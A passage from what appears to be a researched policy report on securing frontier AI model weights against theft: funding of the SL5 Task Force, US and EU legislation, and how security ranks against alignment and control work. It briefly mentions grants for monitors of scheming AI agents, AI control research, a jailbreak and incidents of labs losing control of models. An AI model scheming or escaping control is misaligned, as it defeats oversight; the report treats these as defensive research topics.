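The SL5 Task Force is the clearest case of donors paying for something that no lab would have built alone. Thiergart and colleagues founded it in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). It began with about 50 participants in two groups. Lab executives, officials, data centre operators and chip suppliers looked for obstacles to SL5, while engineers and researchers worked on the technical problems.

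According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report*, Coefficient supported the task force from the start, and more than 100 people took part. By the end of 2025, the task force had finished the first version of the standard, which contains 43 security controls. It based the standard on a catalogue that US government agencies already use, so labs that follow the standard can hire people who know the catalogue. The task force also proposed clearance levels for lab staff and released a free tool for exploring the US military's requirements for classified computing.

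IST thanks Coefficient for its support but does not give a sum. Its list of donors for 2025 also includes Longview, Founders Pledge, the Future of Life Institute, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The list covers everything IST does, from school cybersecurity to nuclear crises, so it doesn't show that any of them paid for SL5 work. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Institute for Security and Technology* records $400,000 from Tallinn in 2024, before the task force existed, but gives no purpose, so it doesn't show that this money paid for SL5 work either.

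The project has since outgrown the organisation where it began. Thiergart now runs Security Level 5, described in his profile at MATS, a research training programme, as an "AI Security Tech Lab". It is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. This is a sensible next step because engineers can learn whether researchers could work under the rules before anyone spends billions on a real building. A mock-up will also test the standard far better than another round of expert comments would.

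### Finding people who can do the work

Most people who work on catastrophic AI risk have no background in information security, so funders have also tried to bring in people who do. Conjecture's bootcamp was meant to teach twenty people over four weeks at about $11,000 per person, according to Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Cybersecurity Bootcamp*. Thiergart mentors people at MATS who want to start new organisations. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours has promoted information security through interviews, some of which it collected in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*.

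It is hard to tell how many people these efforts have placed in lab security jobs. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, but that figure includes people who study alignment or write policy. The bootcamp's figure of twenty is a planned class size, not the number of people hired.

The short courses also don't match the main shortage very well. Chaver thinks the field most needs mid-career engineers from frontier labs, large cloud companies or national security, along with people who can write standards and lead new organisations. A four-week course can teach an experienced engineer what is different about AI, but a beginner who takes it will still lack the ten years of experience defending systems against foreign spies.

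Coefficient Giving's newer programme, the *Navigators Incubator*, is aimed at the people Chaver describes. It offers to match participants' current salaries, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they study a problem and plan a project. The first cohort is for AI security, and Coefficient hopes to see plans that could grow to $10 million or more. If two or three of those projects succeeded, they could double what philanthropists spend on lab security.

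The field has grown but is still small. Chaver counts 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, well above what Zabel and Muehlhauser expected in 2019, although the count covers more kinds of work. Chaver estimates that 150 to 200 people work on protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, more than have worked on all five shortlisted problems combined.

### Is money or talent scarcer?

Several funders think they have more money for AI security than good projects to spend it on. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser (2025) wrote that funders weren't receiving promising applications for most of the work they wanted, including information security. Coefficient Giving had already invited proposals on cybersecurity for model weights under its AI governance programme. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders, Coefficient offers from $200,000 to more than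 $200 million and calls talent "the most important constraint to impact".

Another explanation, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, is that there are too few people to give the money away. If Coefficient's 70 or so AI safety staff give away $1 billion in 2026, each will be responsible for about $14 million on average. Security grants are especially hard to judge, because a grantmaker has to work out whether a new kind of hardware would stop an intelligence agency.

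A commenter on that post disagreed and named five organisations, including METR, Palisade and MATS, that could each put another $10 million to good use. The commenter also complained that organisations plead for applicants and then turn away thousands of capable people. Both objections are fair for AI safety in general but weaker for lab security, where skilled people are probably scarcer than money. Most of the five organisations work on other problems, and few applicants have defended a network against a state.

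Money can still attract some of them. At $500,000 each, $10 million would pay for 20 engineers for a year, which is a third to a half of Chaver's estimate of the number now working full-time. But if all 20 came from security teams at frontier labs, those labs' security would be weaker until they hired replacements. A grant adds more when it brings in someone from a cloud company or a government agency who would not otherwise have worked on AI.

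Small donors may also be more useful than the size of their gifts suggests. Coefficient accounted for about 72% of the 2025 AI safety giving in the first table, and many organisations don't want to depend on one donor for most of their income. If a group takes no more than half its money from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor can let it accept one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient thinks outside donors can find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures makes. Coefficient advises these donors, so it has an interest in saying this, and its estimate covers all AI safety work, not just security.

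### Do labs use what donors pay for?

Even all the AI safety giving expected in 2026 would not pay for secure facilities, so donors rely on a three-step process that Chaver describes. First, a research organisation such as RAND defines a problem and suggests solutions. A technical organisation then makes those solutions usable. Finally, labs adopt them, whether by choice, to meet an industry standard or to comply with a law.

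The research has gone best so far. Chaver points out that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all draw on RAND's report on model weights, and calls the report a voluntary industry standard. That is real influence for a think tank, but the labs have mainly adopted RAND's way of describing the problem. Putting a security level in a policy is much easier than reaching it, and the leading labs remain far from stopping a state attacker.

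Computer chips offer a better example of the whole chain. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, publicly promoted the idea of verifying where advanced chips are. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia then developed it as a feature. This took research, political interest and a company able to build the product. The feature was also far less disruptive for Nvidia than an isolated network would be for a lab.

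Chaver finds the middle of the chain weakest, because for many proposals no organisation outside the labs is doing the engineering. Startups could fill some of the gap, and they have a strong reason to persuade labs to buy their products. But they need revenue soon, and labs aren't yet buying SL5, so a startup might turn to products for ordinary companies unless a donor or government funds it through the unprofitable years.

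The SL5 Task Force has got further than most, since lab engineers helped write its standard and labs are involved in its mock data centres. IST also reports that a lab's head of security urged it to keep pushing for a higher standard. This is encouraging, but sending an engineer to a working group requires little commitment from a lab. It would be stronger evidence if a lab ordered hardware or chose a site because of the standard.

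A low chance of adoption doesn't necessarily make this a bad use of money, because designs are so cheap compared with the facilities. The expected benefit of paying for a design is

*chance that a lab adopts it × chance that the donation made the difference × benefit if it did*

In the earlier invented example, moving from SL4 to SL5 left society $2 billion a year better off after costs. Suppose donors spend $20 million on a design that could make SL5 available one year sooner, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have done the work in time. The donation breaks even if the design has a 2% chance of adoption. At 10%, the donation is worth five times its cost, and at 1% it is worth half its cost.

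Nobody knows whether the real chance is closer to 1% or 10%. It depends much more on governments and competition between labs than on how good the design is. The calculation also includes harm to the whole world, so a donor should compare the result not just with the $20 million cost but with what that money could do for alignment or AI control.

Chaver gives a few reasons to think security would do well in that comparison: its problems are better defined than those in much of alignment research, many of its techniques already exist, and the work should remain useful if AI moves beyond today's language models. Chaver also accepts that some other fields are even smaller and may matter as much. Chaver calls the investigation behind the shortlist "pretty shallow", so it is better evidence that security lacks people than that security should come first.

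### Who pays the people judging the labs?

Few people work on lab security, so the same people appear as funders, advisers and advocates. Muehlhauser helped make the case for security careers in 2019 and later recommended several of the gifts to RAND. A grantmaker can properly fund work he believes in, but RAND's conclusions and Open Philanthropy's enthusiasm for them aren't two fully independent reasons to rank security highly.

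Thiergart also has several roles. A staff profile at the Institute for Security and Technology lists work advising on AI grants at the Foresight Institute, and Foresight features the SL5 Task Force in its own AI security programme. It would be a conflict of interest if Thiergart advised on money for the task force, but neither profile suggests this. Funders can reduce the risk by having outsiders review such grants, although few outsiders understand the subject because the field has only about 50 full-time workers.

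Money from the AI companies is a bigger concern. Meta, Microsoft and AWS all give to IST, and all three could face large costs or win large contracts if its SL5 standard became mandatory. The standard doesn't look weakened, since it requires measures that no lab now takes. Donors would have more reason to worry if a later version dropped the most expensive controls.

Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Tallinn. The Forum, which is the labs' own industry body, took over the fund after the independent institute that first ran it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported more than $5 million for 11 projects, including monitors for scheming AI agents and a way to detect biological threats.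 These are reasonable projects for labs to support, but a fund they control is a poor place to seek money for investigating their own security.

The problem could grow as more philanthropic money comes from AI fortunes. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes cybersecurity among its priorities and may give $250 million in 2026. Anthropic's stock market listing could also turn its founders and staff into major donors, and some people in AI safety already worry that grantees will feel pressure to accept the company's view of the risks. These donors may know more about lab security than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose if a grantee finds that their lab's defences are weak. Research that might embarrass a lab will therefore need money from people who don't own part of it.

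## What has the safety community asked governments to do about lab security, and what has it got?

Donors can pay for secure designs, but some of the work needs a government, which can test a lab's defences with real intelligence officers, build a facility that costs billions and make every lab follow the same rule. People who work on AI safety and security have asked the US government for all three. So far they have got official statements of concern, promises of advice and a few disclosure requirements, but no law that requires a lab to be able to stop a state attacker.

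### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo makes the most detailed request, a two- to three-year national effort to make SL5 available. White House staff would coordinate it, and agencies that already have the relevant skills would do the work.

| Part of the plan | Who would lead it | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The NSA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA | Search labs' code for flaws, rewrite insecure parts, prove mathematically that key programs are correct |
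| Hardware | DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department | Develop tamper-resistant equipment, trace where AI hardware comes from |
| Staff | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with Pentagon counterintelligence | Design screening for people with sensitive access |
| Buildings | The Defense and Energy Departments, with CAISI | Study feasibility, build small prototypes, then build full-scale facilities |
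| Attack tests | The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command | Attack the most important AI systems every quarter, as a foreign state would |
| Intelligence | The intelligence agencies | Look for plots against labs and warn them |

The prototype buildings would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. Engineers would use the buildings to test equipment. The buildings could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need more protection than its developer could give. Moving the model would help only if the developer deleted its other copies and nobody had already stolen one.

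The attack tests may be the best value in the plan. Government red teams would try to reach a lab's systems using zero-days, physical break-ins and employees' login details. If a team got the weights out, the lab could hardly dismiss the results as an outsider's guess. The tests would also cost far less than a secure data centre, and Nevo thinks each part of the plan is worth doing even if the rest never happens. One drawback is that the intelligence agencies would learn how to break into every leading lab, which should worry anyone who fears government control of AI.

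Nevo would require labs to fix the worst flaws these tests found, but leaves open whether labs would have to adopt most of the other tools. The government could later require those tools, reward labs for using them, or let labs decide. Staff screening might need changes to employment law, and Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for such changes.

### Leaving the decision to the labs

The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar request in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It wanted the government to support preparations for SL5 and let each lab decide whether to use it. The preparations were meant to let a lab switch on SL5 within one to three months of deciding to.

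The institute thought the United States might want SL5 in use in as little as one or two years, a period that ends in March 2027. The draft standard from the institute's own task force now allows six months for the switch to SL5 and aims to make it available by 2028 or 2029. Either the need was less urgent than the institute feared, or the preparations are late.

It also asked for limited exemptions from antitrust law, the rules that stop competitors from colluding. Labs face many of the same expensive problems, such as dividing up information without slowing researchers down, and could solve them more cheaply together. An exemption might also let them agree to adopt costly security measures at the same time.

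Some advocates have suggested using export controls, which would not need a new law. Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. If officials put frontier models under these rules, labs would need licences before giving many foreign employees access, and the government could make background checks a condition of those licences. This would reduce the risk from insiders, but it would also make it harder for labs to employ foreign researchers, and the licence requirement would not apply to spies who are American citizens.

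### Requests for binding rules

Other proposals would put legal duties on the labs. In 2025 Anthropic suggested that developers publish a framework for safe development and certify that they follow it. Anthropic's June 2026 framework added security duties but didn't specify which attackers a lab must stop. Amodei's November plan called for evaluators inside labs.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to a defined standard. Government scientists and security agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as officials do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. If each level also listed the attackers its safeguards must stop, the levels would be a legal version of RAND's scale. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels,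 which is ambitious given how sharply RAND's experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5.

Any such rule depends on having enough inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for CAISI to test every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. Security inspectors would be even harder to find, because so few people have the skills and the labs employ some of them.

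### What the White House has done

The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect AI from hackers and insiders. It also called for technical standards for high-security data centres that the military and intelligence agencies would use. Both ideas resemble what Nevo and the institute wanted. But the plan required nothing of companies, and a standard for military data centres protects a lab's weights only if the lab stores them in such a centre or copies the design.

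President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it does not require labs to improve their security (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Its main provision for frontier models is a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The arrangement's cybersecurity and insider-risk conditions cover only the government's access, so they would protect a model from leaks by officials but do little to protect the copy at the lab.

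The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing for developing or releasing them. That need not rule out security requirements, since a government can tell a company how to guard a model without deciding whether the company may release it. But this order neither sets security requirements nor makes companies get approval before a release.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used powers it already had. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department told Anthropic to get a licence before sharing its Mythos and Fable models with foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employs in the United States. Mills calls this the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. The Biden administration had written a rule to control the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump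 administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days. Although they were a response to a jailbreak and not to theft, they show that officials can restrict who sees a model inside a lab without waiting for Congress. To avoid another worldwide shutdown, a rule against theft would need to give labs time to determine which employees could keep their access.

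### A playbook from the NSA

In June 2025 two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act in the House. It would direct the NSA to write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. According to PYMNTS, the Senate version covers model weights, insider threats, network access and counter-espionage. The NSA would report to the congressional intelligence committees within 180 days and again a year later. The playbook would also recommend protections for model architectures, according to ExecutiveGov.

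This bill is aimed more directly at state attackers than any other federal bill described here. But the playbook would only offer advice, and labs can already get advice from RAND's report and the draft SL5 standard. The NSA could add secret knowledge of how foreign services choose and attack their targets. Much of that might have to stay in a classified version, which would help only labs whose staff have security clearances. The playbook would therefore be more useful alongside Nevo's proposal to speed up clearances for key people in the industry.

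### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill with wider duties. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unpublished weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". These duties would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. An independent auditor would check every year that each developer was following its framework.

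METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every company policy it studied already included a commitment to protect weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves. The FRONTIER Act would make it illegal for a large developer to break the promises in its framework. Companies can currently weaken their policies whenever they like. Under the bill, they could still revise a framework, but they would have to publish a justification for any major change within 30 days.

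The bill doesn't set a security level. It would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks, including the part on weights. This may be the best chance for advocates of high security to influence the rules. The under secretary could require labs to aim for SL4 once a model can automate AI research, or could ask only for a general description of their cybersecurity.

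If the legal minimum for security were vague, the law might encourage labs to promise less. A lab could be fined for breaking a promise to stop state attackers, but it would be hard to prove that it had broken a promise to use "appropriate safeguards".

The fines may also be too small. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million a year for a single continuing violation. In the earlier invented example, moving from SL3 to SL4 cost $2 billion a year. Even if the under secretary required SL4, a lab that considered only these costs would save money by paying the fine, unless the government could prove at least six separate violations.

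Emergency orders would be a stronger threat. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying an order could cost a lab $10 million per violation per day, or $3.65 billion a year. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so very poor security might justify an order. But stopping a lab from using a model doesn't make the stored weights more secure. The secretary could require better security before lifting the order. However, a final order would expire after 90 days without a new finding of risk, and a lab can't build an isolated data centre in that time.

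The bill's reporting rule is stricter. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that unauthorised access to weights would count as a critical safety incident even if it caused no harm, so a lab that discovered a theft would have to tell the under secretary. This would help most with secret thefts by spy agencies, which companies have little reason to reveal.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that an earlier draft of the bill would have had the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, audit the security measures that protect model weights. This could have given Congress an independent view of the gap between labs' promises and their defences. The FRONTIER Act leaves out that audit and instead has the office study whether the outside auditors are independent.

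LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. It had not become law by early December. The bill will probably lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. If the next Congress passed the same text in July 2027, developers would have until July 2028 to publish their frameworks.

### Other bills in Congress

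The request for an antitrust exemption has also reached Congress. Representative Bob Latta proposed an amendment that would let companies share information about certain AI security risks and coordinate ways to reduce them, including delays (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In July, Latta and Representative George Whitesides put forward a bill with a similar exemption, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Such an exemption would remove a legal obstacle to cooperation but would not require labs to do anything.

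Most other recent proposals focus on what happens before a model is released. Mills reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced in September 2026, would give the NSA full access to powerful models to test whether they help with cyberattacks or weapons. The same month, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block the release of unsafe models. They had not yet published a text.

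Blocking a release does nothing to stop theft and could make it more likely. A government that blocks a model signals to foreign intelligence services that the model is unusually powerful, while the weights stay in a lab that may be at SL3. A power to block releases would therefore be safer if it came with a duty to protect the blocked model.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, in November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists provisions for safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and emergency powers, but doesn't mention protecting weights. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Advocates could ask them to add a security requirement, which would take much less political effort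 than promoting a separate bill.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, proposed in Congress in December 2024, would have made developers follow cybersecurity standards and created an office to review models for national security risks (AGORA, 2024). It lapsed without becoming law.

### The laws in force

Congress has passed one measure that could lead to binding requirements. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, covering insider threats, tampering and theft, and to write them into its contracts. The Pentagon could use them to demand protection against state attackers, since foreign militaries are its main concern. But the requirements would bind only labs that want Pentagon contracts, and such a lab might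 protect just the copy of a model it supplies to the Pentagon while keeping the original on its ordinary systems.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers large developers whether or not they sell to the government. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that these developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. Each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. As with the FRONTIER Act, developers must follow what they publish, but they decide how much protection to promise.

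SB 53 requires labs to report the theft of model weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A lab that discovered that a foreign agency had copied its best model might therefore not have to report it to California. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap.

The FRONTIER Act would also restrict new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. According to its summary, this is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Advocates of lab security would gain a stronger reporting rule but might lose the chance to test tougher rules in one state first. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would instead let states go further than the federal law.

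The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This requirement is more specific than California's law, but a company can meet the stated minimum without planning to stop a foreign intelligence service.

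CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the state and international frameworks it compared require security measures such as protecting weights. Advocates have therefore largely persuaded lawmakers to include security in AI law, but have had much less success getting them to specify how strong it must be.

### Does any law require protection against states?

None of these laws requires a lab to reach SL4, SL5 or any equivalent level. The table gives the position in December 2026.

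| Measure | What it does about lab security | Binding on labs? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires "adequate" protection for the most capable models | Yes | In force since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Asks companies to name the attackers they will stop | Only for companies that sign | Published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers describe their protections and follow the description | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
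| US AI Action Plan | Recommends help for developers and standards for secure data centres | No | Published July 2025 |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Tells the Pentagon to set security requirements for AI suppliers | Only through contracts | Law since December 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Declares a policy against theft | No | Signed June 2026 |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Would have the NSA write a playbook | No | Introduced June 2025, with a later Senate version |
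| FRONTIER Act | Would make developers publish and follow protections and report thefts | Yes, if passed | Introduced July 2026 |
| Antitrust exemption | Would let companies cooperate on certain AI security risks | No | Introduced July 2026 |

This is partly because the leading advocates didn't ask for a compulsory level. Nevo and the Institute for Security and Technology wanted optionality, meaning strong security that labs could switch on quickly when they needed it. Requiring SL5 today would also make little sense, because no lab could comply. It is fairer to judge the government by whether it is paying for the preparations, and its record on that is still weak. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the FRONTIER Act provides for the prototype buildings or the regular attack tests that Nevo wants.

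A lab could probably reach SL4, though, if it accepted slower research. A law could require SL4 only for the most dangerous models and give developers a few years' notice. To make the requirement enforceable, lawmakers would need a better test than RAND's lists of measures. They could require a lab to withstand a government red team, which would show directly whether a skilled attacker could steal the weights.

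All of these ideas face political obstacles. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that AI bills have gained little traction in this Congress. American officials were also urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. An advocate with limited time may get more from the Pentagon's contract rules, which don't need another vote in Congress, than from a new bill.

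### Arguing from competition with China

Advocates disagree about how to persuade politicians. The quickest way to interest many of them is to say that China will steal American AI. All four sponsors of the NSA playbook bill made some version of this argument in the press release *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025). In it, John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, said that "the U.S. must win the AI race". The argument appeals to members of both parties, including some on the committees that oversee the intelligence agencies.

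Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi (2025), defends arguing on these terms in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*. Mowshowitz disagrees with putting the race ahead of human survival but says a government that does so should at least "try and actually win it". The post is mainly about advanced chip sales but applies the same reasoning to security. Mowshowitz argues that more work on alignment and security would help the United States compete, because people can make better use of AI they trust. Politicians who care only about winning would then have a reason to support this work.

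In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this a common mistake in the safety community. He thinks people who see a race as inevitable end up pushing others towards it, and asked whether trying to win was "exactly the opposite" of what would promote international cooperation. Another commenter replied that Mowshowitz was only showing people who already believed in the race what followed from their own view. That is a fair defence of the logic, but politicians may remember the part about winning and forget that their adviser disagreed with it.

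The disagreement matters because the value of SL5 depends on how the leader uses its lead. In the earlier example, preventing a theft lowered the chance of disaster by 6 percentage points if the leader was careful and raised it by 3 points if the leader raced. If *p* is the chance that the leader is careful, the average benefit in percentage points is

*6p − 3(1 − p) = 9p − 3*

Suppose a neutral argument has a 10% chance of producing a strong security law and leaves *p* at 0.5, for an expected benefit of 0.15 points. An argument about beating China might double the chance of a law to 20% but lower *p* by making the government less willing to slow down. If *p* falls only to 0.45, the expected benefit rises to 0.21 points. If *p* falls to 0.3, the law does more harm than good. On these invented numbers, the argument about China is better only if *p* stays above about 0.42.

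Nobody has measured how much campaigning for security changes a government's attitude to the race. The effect might be small, because American politicians were talking about beating China long before anyone asked them to protect model weights. It is also uncertain how much support an appeal to competition gains. California passed SB 53 as a law about catastrophic risks, while the NSA playbook bill, which appealed to competition, was still waiting for a vote months after its introduction. But Congress did include AI security in a defence act, and such acts are usually justified by rivalry with other powers. California and Congress differ in too many ways for these cases to show which argument works better.

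Some people in the safety community suggest a middle course of working with national security officials but choosing requests and wording carefully. These officials know the most about foreign espionage, and any treaty with China would need their help. Critics reply that intelligence agencies have done great harm in the name of national security, especially during the Cold War, and may use AI for their own ends once they help guard it.

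Advocates of lab security could word their case carefully by arguing that no company should let anyone steal a dangerous technology, whether the thief works for China, a criminal gang or a rival firm. This argument gives politicians a reason to protect the weights but not to build the next model faster. It may be less likely to persuade them to pay for SL5, since the main reason for SL5 is the threat from the most capable states. Advocates who ask for SL5 will have to talk about China, but they can ask for inspections and a joint slowdown in the same meeting.

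## Which assumptions decide how high security ranks?

Most people who have compared lab security with other AI safety work think it is important, but they disagree about whether it should come first. Some rank careers, while others rank research projects or ways to spend the next dollar. They also make different assumptions about when powerful AI will arrive, who will misuse it and what the leading lab will do with its lead.

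### Where people have ranked security

*What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives security one of its highest rankings. Hobbhahn, who works at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, asks what labs should do if AI can replace a top AI researcher by 2027 and no lab will accept a delay of more than three months. At a minimum, the plan requires labs to reach SL4 by then and to be able to detect or stop the first AI that greatly speeds up research if it is secretly working against them.

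Hobbhahn puts security in the top layer of the plan, along with AI control, evaluations and monitoring of models' reasoning. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is in the second layer because a breakthrough within two or three years seems unlikely. Security therefore outranks some alignment research but not all of it. Hobbhahn calls the post "low-effort" and asks security experts for better suggestions.

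In *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023), the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours also placed information security among the highest-impact careers it had studied. In March 2025, it published a collection of interviews in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained why humanity's future could depend on information security.

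The organisation's recent advice is more qualified. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a 2026 career guide, recommends the field to people who have security experience or can gain it quickly. The guide's definition of the field includes AI control and treaty verification as well as protecting labs from theft. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* marks six careers as a "key bottleneck", including grantmaking, technical governance and recruiting people into AI safety. AI security and technical safety research are both listed without that label, so the list gives no reason to prefer alignment to security.

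In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk said where they thought extra resources should go. About 73% wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize lasting power. On average, they leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to preventing takeover by misaligned AI. When they chose up to three fields for much more investment, they picked advocacy and policy most often, and only 15% picked technical safety research. Critics objected that the group over-represented one circle of opinion. The answers also concern extra resources, so a respondent could think misalignment is the biggest danger and still want those resources to go elsewhere.

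*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of security with other technical work. The researchers asked 53 experts to score areas of AI research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant how much solving the problem would reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractability meant how much progress an extra $10 million could buy in two years. The table shows some of the results.

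| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Importance × tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 |
| Hardware that protects models while they run | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
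| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |

Security scored about as high as the leading areas for importance but much lower for tractability. It still scored roughly as well as work on getting models to reveal what they know, a long-standing problem in alignment. The comparison therefore favours evaluations and monitoring over security, but it doesn't favour alignment research as a whole over security.

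These scores are a rough guide, because only four people rated weight security and most respondents specialised in machine learning or computer science. O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and did not score neglectedness, on which security might have done well. The $10 million limit also puts security at a disadvantage, because that sum buys many evaluations but very little secure hardware. For security engineering, O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years, which the biggest funders can now afford.

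### How soon will AI automate AI research?

The sooner AI takes over most AI research, the more dangerous a stolen model is and the less time labs have to protect it. If this happens in 2027, labs will have to rely on measures they can install quickly, such as removing people's access to the weights. If it happens in the early 2030s, SL5 facilities could be ready, and the designs and hardware that donors fund now could matter a great deal. If it takes until the 2040s, labs can wait for cheaper equipment.

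Preparing for SL5 is therefore most valuable to someone who expects automation a few years after the facilities could open. The $20 million design in the earlier example would break even with a 2% chance of adoption. If there is a 40% chance that the design comes too late to matter, it would need a 3.3% chance of adoption to break even.

The 59 leaders gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of today's jobs. Those jobs include manual work, so AI could automate AI research well before then. Leaders who expected such AI by 2032 tended to want more spending on misalignment than those who expected it later. Short timelines can therefore raise the priority of alignment as well as security.

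### Can strong security be ready in time?

In January 2025, Hobbhahn thought labs probably couldn't put every SL5 measure in place within two or three years. Ladish had estimated that SL5 might take five years of research and development. Both views fit the draft standard's target of 2028 or 2029.

Reaching SL4 sooner might not be enough. In a reply to Hobbhahn, Asher Brass warned that the most capable states would probably still steal the weights from an SL4 lab if they made it a top priority. Some safety researchers therefore want SL5 by the time AI makes AI research ten times faster, and similar protection for training methods soon after.

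They hope for an 80% to 90% chance of resisting one of China's three highest-priority cyber operations for two years. But if three equally advanced labs each had an independent 80% chance of protecting their weights, the chance that all three would succeed would be only 51%.

A sceptic who used to work in formal security doubts that anyone could achieve even 80% for a file in regular use, and expects labs to reject the strictest measures, adopt weaker ones and call them equivalent. People who share this view should put less money into SL5 and more into safeguards that survive theft, but they can still support SL3.

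### Would the leader use its lead for safety?

Hobbhahn assumes that the leading lab's managers can be trusted to use their first automated researchers mainly for safety. Those systems might then do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, or more than eight years' worth per month, so even a short secure lead would be extremely valuable. But if the lab used the same systems to build a stronger model, the extra time might do nothing for safety.

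A survey of national security practitioners gives some reason for caution about that assumption. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept for pushing on to maintain American leadership. One respondent nevertheless expected safety to "occupy a back seat to rapid development". The survey closed before several of the recent incidents in which labs lost control of models, and these may have changed some views.

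The assumption matters much less to someone whose main aim is to keep models away from criminals.

### Is the first developer or the thief more dangerous?

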